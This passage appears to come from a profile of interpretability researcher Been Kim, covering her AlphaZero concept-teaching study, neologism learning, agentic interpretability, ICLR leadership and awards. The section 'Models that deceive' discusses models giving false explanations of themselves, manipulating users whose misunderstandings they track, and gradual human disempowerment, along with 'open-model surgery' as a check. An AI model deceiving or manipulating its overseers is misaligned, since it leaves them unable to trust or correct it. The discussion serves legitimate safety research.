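The paper reports the last gain as 6 points, but its counts give 9. The players' combined accuracy rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

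The paper reports the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 if eight concepts improved, three stayed level and two got worse. The gain is probably still real, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

A bigger problem is that the cause of the improvement is unclear. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply learn to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas all the time. That is plausible, but better evidence would have come from a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers ran this kind of comparison on the student program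 but not on the people. The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, therefore shows that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after a short lesson, but leaves open whether they learned the particular concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles suit grandmasters, who are used to learning from examples. In most other fields, people would need a way to talk about what a machine has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that ordinary words for this are often misleading. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

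A good new word would also determine how much detail an explanation needs. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague a basis for controlling or trusting a model. Words that survive in everyday language, such as "doomscroll", tend to fall between these extremes, and people can combine them with other words.

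Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might replace a new word, but they compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Their claim is therefore weaker than the paper's title, since new words may be more convenient without being strictly necessary. To the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they grow, they reply that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what those systems do.

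A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Their method adds a new word and trains only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the user doesn't type the new word, the model behaves exactly as before. In one early test, they asked Google's small open model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. A new word trained to mean "give a different answer" made the guesses much more varied.

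Kim also co-authored *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which tested the method more thoroughly. The researchers added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, to 700 questions. For each question, they supplied answers with the property they wanted, such as flattery or brevity, and ordinary answers without it. Training adjusted the new word until the model favoured answers with the property. Across seven properties, the new words moved the model an average of 92 percent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The weakest result was 36 percent, for long answers.

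They also asked the model what the new words meant. Nobody had trained it on definitions, but it described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check whether the descriptions were accurate, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the new words. On average, the descriptions had 83 percent of the effect of the training examples.

The model gave a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word that produced single-sentence answers. No person would take "Give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but the instruction cut Gemma's answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16. It also cut the median length of answers from a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

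The 83 percent figure needs some care because the stronger model wrote its descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and some of those answers displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. The researchers suspect that, for the word that makes Gemma say "like", the stronger model simply noticed how often Gemma said "like" in its answers. More importantly for Kim's larger aim, the seven properties were all human concepts. The closest the paper comes to a machine concept is a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it had only examples in the prompt. The word gives people a way to refer to a machine's preference, but they still have to work out what the preference is.

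### Asking the model to teach

Kim next proposed having the model help with that work. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and her Google DeepMind colleagues John Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord suggest that a language model should act like a good teacher whose subject is itself. In agentic interpretability, as they define it, the model takes the initiative instead of only answering questions, the explanation develops over a conversation, and the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands to help the user understand the model better.

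To qualify, an assistant would have to adapt its answer to "why did you do that?" to the person asking. It might remember that you have never studied statistics, notice from your follow-up that you misread a term, and suggest an experiment to clear it up. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds the limit of what a player understands, introduces a superhuman concept under a new name, and sets puzzles on it. They also imagine a model trained on a project's whole history of code and experiments that could point out patterns its developers had missed.

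Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, which opens the model up. This includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms piece by piece. Inspection aims at a complete account and produces something other researchers can check, such as a circuit diagram. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and it differs from user to user. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. Despite these limits, they expect conversation to help more people keep up with AI systems as the systems become more capable. They value this in itself, not only as a means to fixing bugs.

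The proposal has no experiments, and Kim and colleagues admit that it would be hard to test. Each person's replies change the explanation, so researchers can't show the same one to many people, as they could in an ordinary study. They call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They suggest testing whether users can predict what the model will do in new cases, or whether users get better at a real task, such as winning chess games. Language models could stand in for people during early development. These measures are sensible and close to the ones that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017. But a simulated student may not get confused in the ways that real people do, so testing with one could miss the confusion that the method is meant to fix.

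### Models that deceive

Agentic interpretability relies on models explaining themselves, and those explanations can be false. Kim and colleagues concede that it may not be the right tool if a model is successfully deceptive, and that inspection may be better where safety is at stake. In mid-2025, they argued that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people had time to learn from cooperative ones.

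They also propose "open-model surgery", an analogy to brain operations in which surgeons talk to the patient. Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the network while asking the model to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence that the researchers control.

This could catch some lies, but an honest model could also give a wrong explanation during the surgery, since Kim and colleagues say that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. Researchers would need some other way to tell a mistake from a lie.

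One co-author, who calls the ideas Kim's "brainchild", still aims to find robust ways of interpreting potentially deceptive systems, and guesses that agentic interpretability isn't especially suited to that. The co-author expects that understanding AI systems better will be good for people, but worries that models which understand human psychology better may also become better at deceiving. They would hesitate to make such techniques standard practice before there are better solutions to deception.

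That worry overlaps with a paper Kim had already co-authored. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list strong manipulation skills and offensive hacking among the capabilities that could make future AI extremely dangerous. They want developers to test whether a model has such capabilities and is inclined to use them for harm. Kim was one of 21 authors, so the paper is limited evidence of her own priorities, though her website repeats its main claim that evaluation is critical. A model that tracks what its user misunderstands has information that could help it manipulate that user, so it is an obvious candidate for these tests.

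Kim's own argument that her work helps AI safety is mostly about a slower danger. In June 2025 she and her co-authors presented the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of their future by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, without any sudden takeover. Kim and her co-authors argue that people who understand what the systems are doing have an alternative to deferring to them. In April 2026 Kim gave a talk with a similarly hopeful title, *Better Together: The Case for Human-AGI Synergy* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

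A reader of the forum post objected that the problem is incentives rather than ignorance. A company may knowingly hand decisions to machines because its competitors do. A reply conceded that agentic interpretability is not a full answer, but argued that it would narrow the gap between work done by AI agents alone and work that a person follows. This defence is reasonable if keeping a person involved is too expensive mainly because the person can't follow the work, but if the person is simply slower, a better explanation won't remove the pressure to leave them out.

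## Conference leadership, teaching and awards

Kim published most of her research at conferences, and since 2016 she has also helped run them. Conferences are the main place to publish in machine learning, as journals are in medicine. Authors submit complete papers months in advance, and other researchers review them before acceptance. The people who run a conference therefore influence which work the field reads and whose careers advance.

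### Who decides what

*Lecture 16*, from the Russian university Skoltech, describes how ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) reviewed papers for its 2023 conference. Authors submitted by September 2022, and each paper received at least three reviews. An area chair then wrote an overall assessment, a senior area chair confirmed it, and the programme chairs released the decision in January, more than three months before the conference.

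More senior conference organisers have less contact with individual papers. The year-on-year changes in ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) imply that the 2024 conference received 7,262 submissions and accepted 2,260 of them, or 31 percent. It had 8,950 reviewers, 624 area chairs and 60 senior area chairs, which comes to about 12 papers for each area chair and 120 for each senior area chair. Programme chairs, led by a senior programme chair, can't read thousands of papers, so they mostly set rules, settle hard cases and keep standards consistent. The general chair is responsible for the whole event, including the budget and the other chairs. The board continues from year to year and handles questions that go beyond a single conference.

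### Running ICLR

Kim and Graham Taylor of the University of Guelph were the workshop chairs for ICLR 2019. A workshop is a half-day or full-day meeting on one topic, with more room for discussion than the main programme. ICLR's *Call For Workshop Proposals* described these informal meetings as new that year. Its examples of new topics began with "Interpretable machine learning", while none of its examples from previous years concerned interpretability. In the emailed version, signed "Been and Graham", the chairs particularly encouraged new topics and formats. For 2024, ICLR received 103 proposals for 20 workshop places, according to *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* by Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues.

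Kim was senior programme chair of ICLR 2023, under general chair Yan Liu. insideBIGDATA's *ICLR 2023 Paper Award Winners* (2023), which carried the conference's announcement, reports 4,938 submissions and 1,574 acceptances, with acceptances up 44 percent from 2022. RIKEN AIP (2023), a Japanese research centre, and Skoltech both reported 4,966 submissions. The acceptance rate is about 32 percent on either count.

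The conference took place in Kigali, Rwanda. It was the first major AI conference in Africa and ICLR's first in-person meeting since the pandemic. Liu and Kim (2023) explained the plans in *Get Ready for ICLR 2023*. After many rounds of discussion, the organising committee and the board settled on three days of main programme and two of workshops, with talks and posters in person and a livestream of the talks. The committee added office hours with senior researchers, a machine-learning competition on problems facing African societies, and a track for two-page "tiny papers", meant to help people from more varied backgrounds enter the field.

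Liu and Kim also had to defend higher fees. They wrote that the conference cost "drastically more" because prices had risen, sponsorship had fallen, the venue held only 2,000 people and cheap virtual registration had left little in reserve. At least one author of every accepted paper had to register. The higher fees and the registration rule were in some tension with the aim of widening access, though the fees also paid for childcare and lunches. The conference had 3,758 participants, in person or online, down from 5,200 at the all-virtual conference the year before.

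Kim's office also involved her in ethics review. According to an ICLR account by the programme chairs and the ethics review chair, the four programme chairs and the senior chair went through 190 papers with ethics flags, about 4 percent of submissions. They handled suspected plagiarism themselves and sent papers with possibly offensive language to an ethics committee. Models with potential biases went to the committee only if they had been deployed or could cause immediate harm. If authors seemed to have no right to use their data, the case went to the senior programme chair, the general chair and ICLR's lawyers, so Kim had a direct part in those decisions.

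The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. As an experiment, the organisers accepted five technically sound papers on condition that the authors first resolve the committee's concerns. To save time, the organisers began the ethics review with papers that reviewers had scored above 4.5 out of 10 on average, and included lower-scoring papers only if they might accept them.

ICLR's *Organizing Committee* lists Kim as general chair for 2024, with Yisong Yue of Caltech as senior programme chair. The Vienna conference drew 6,533 participants, up from 2,600 in 2019. The day before it opened, ICLR (2024) announced that an investigation, much of it done by automated scripts, had found plagiarism, papers submitted to two conferences at once, and evidence that groups of reviewers and authors were colluding. The organisers called these "only a handful of cases" but said they had reason to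 believe the same things were happening at many top AI conferences. They set up a committee to recommend penalties and began working with other conferences on joint investigations. The statement is unsigned, so Kim's own views can't be inferred from it.

The ICLR 2024 organising committee and the editors of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also jointly announced a place at the conference for authors whose papers the journal had singled out. ICLR gave its first Test of Time award the same year, for work from 2013 and 2014 with lasting impact, but according to ICLR, the programme chairs made the choice.

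Kim's website lists her as a member of the ICLR board but gives no dates. ICLR's *May 2021* list of officers for the following year doesn't include her on the board, so she must have joined later. Peer review has become harder to organise since she was general chair. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 19,525 submissions, 2.7 times as many as in 2024.

### NeurIPS, FAccT and Women in Machine Learning

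NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018, published the Bayesian Case Model and the saliency sanity checks. Kim has served there since 2017 as an area chair, senior area chair or senior programme committee member. She gives one span of years for all three roles, so it isn't clear when she became a senior area chair. She has no higher NeurIPS office on record, so her claim to have led a major conference is based on her role at ICLR.

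She lists the same kinds of role at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, since 2019, and at ICLR and the statistics conference AISTATS since 2020. She is also an area chair at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and a member of the steering committee that guides it from year to year. ICLR's *Organizers* page for 2023 describes her as a former executive board member and vice-president of Women in Machine Learning, an organisation that supports women in the field.

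### Teaching a new subfield

In 2016, before she held any of ICLR's senior posts, Kim co-organised two workshops, one at NIPS on interpretable machine learning for complex systems and one at ICML on human interpretability. She helped organise the ICML workshop again in 2017, 2018 and 2020. A recurring workshop gives researchers on a new topic a regular place to meet and present unfinished work, which they need when few reviewers at the main conference know the subject.

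Tutorials reach researchers and students who don't yet work on the topic. Kim gave one at ICML in 2017, the year she and Doshi-Velez proposed their three levels of evaluation. In 2018 she taught at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, and at the Deep Learning Summer School in Toronto. In 2019 she taught tutorials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and in 2021 she taught at the Machine Learning Summer School. The CVPR audience was particularly important because TCAV and most saliency methods explained image networks, so the people who built those networks were the most likely to use these methods.

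She also spoke to broader audiences. At Stanford's Women in Data Science conference, she gave a talk called *Interpretability For Everyone* (Kim, 2020), in which she reviewed the field's progress and presented her work on checking popular methods and on explanations for lay people. Some of the tools from her lectures had failed basic tests.

Interpretability became an established subject over these years. Kim gave a keynote in 2018 at a workshop on visualisation for explaining AI. The workshop's second edition, in 2019, drew nearly 200 people, according to LIRIS's *Best paper Award at the International Workshop "Visualization for AI Explainability" 2019*. ICLR's 2024 topic list included interpretability both as a social concern and as a way of studying what networks learn. Brandt's *ICLR 2024 Review* lists it among that year's six dominant keywords, alongside large language models and reinforcement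 learning.

The evidence for how much of this growth Kim caused is indirect. She worked with co-organisers throughout, and the whole field was expanding, so there would have been more papers on interpretability in any case. Opaque networks were also coming into use in medicine and other serious applications, which gave people a practical reason to want explanations. The workshops and tutorials are the best evidence for her influence, because they came early and dealt directly with interpretability. Her later offices are weaker evidence, because a general chair oversees a conference on all of deep learning and doesn't choose papers by topic. Her appointment is probably better evidence of the standing that interpretability researchers had already gained.

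### Prizes

TCAV, her method for testing whether a concept matters to a network, won a 2019 award from Netexplo, an observatory that looks for promising digital innovations around the world. The ten winners came from a pool of 2,500 and appeared at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris that April. Kim calls the prize the "UNESCO Netexplo award", and other winners use similar names, but UNESCO was mainly a host and partner. Furhat Robotics, another 2019 winner, reported that UNESCO had co-hosted the Netexplo forum since 2011 and quoted a Netexplo executive as saying that Netexplo gives the awards.

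Nation's *Discovering emerging digital innovation* (2019), a column by the Kenyan academic Bitange Ndemo, confirms the year by discussing TCAV among the innovations at the 2019 forum. Ndemo sat on the advisory board of academics that recommends candidates, and he describes the award as UNESCO's own. Delegates at the forum voted I-Cut the overall winner of the ten. The app, made by five Kenyan teenagers, helps girls at risk of genital mutilation. Another of the ten was a shirt that lets deaf people feel orchestral music, and CuteCircuit's *UNESCO NETEXPLO INNOVATION AWARD 2019* describes its trophy as a golden robot. The judges looked for social promise across all of digital technology, so the award is not a technical judgment of whether TCAV's explanations are accurate.

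Researchers gave Kim her other two honours, both honourable mentions for best paper in 2019. She was the fifth author on each paper. One was at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for a tool that helped pathologists search for similar images from past patients. The images an algorithm finds may not be similar in the way a doctor needs for a particular diagnosis, so the tool let doctors specify which kind of similarity mattered, partly by using a direction for each concept, as TCAV does.

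Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested the tool in two evaluations with pathologists, who found the images more useful for diagnosis and preferred the tool to a traditional interface. The pathologists also used it in a way the designers hadn't planned, to work out whether a mistake was the algorithm's or their own. These evaluations are much closer to the application-grounded testing that Kim and Doshi-Velez had called for than most of the evidence for TCAV itself. But the pathologists' greater trust in the algorithm helps patients only if the algorithm is reliable, and the researchers reported no loss of diagnostic accuracy rather than a gain.

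The second honourable mention was for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* at HCOMP, a conference on combining human and machine computation. Isaac Lage, Doshi-Velez, Kim and four others ran a large study of which features make an explanation easier to use, and in which settings. Functionally-grounded evaluations depend on results like these.

### Invitations and publicity

Kim gave keynotes at HCOMP in 2019, at the European machine-learning conference ECML in 2020, and at ICLR in 2022, where she argued for learning new concepts from machines. She also spoke at a Federal Reserve symposium on AI in 2021. The keynote invitations may be better evidence of her standing among researchers than the Netexplo award, because conferences offer very few of them. In 2025, ICLR had six invited talks and 3,704 accepted papers.

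Kim spoke at a G20 meeting in Argentina in 2018, though her website gives the year as 2018 in one place and 2019 in another. An early MLconf biography gives 2018 and describes the meeting as a summit on the digital economy. Argentina held the G20 presidency that year, and Japan took over for 2019. The wrong date has probably lasted because organisers reuse an old biography. The biography for her April 2026 talk, *Better Together*, gives 2019 and still places her at Google Brain.

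Her work received its best-known publicity in May 2019, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented TCAV in his keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. He offered it as an example of building AI for everyone. The keynote shows that Google wanted to be associated with the method, but not how widely its engineers used it.

Independent coverage had begun earlier, when the *Wall Street Journal* featured her 2014 paper with Rudin on what data can reveal about meetings. *MIT Technology Review* later covered her study of whether neural networks recognize incomplete outlines as whole shapes. Brian Christian discussed her work in a chapter of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book for general readers about making AI systems do what people want. Popular accounts of TCAV could be imprecise about what it measures. For example, Ndemo wrote in the column that it gives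 the weight of each concept in a decision, but a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect.
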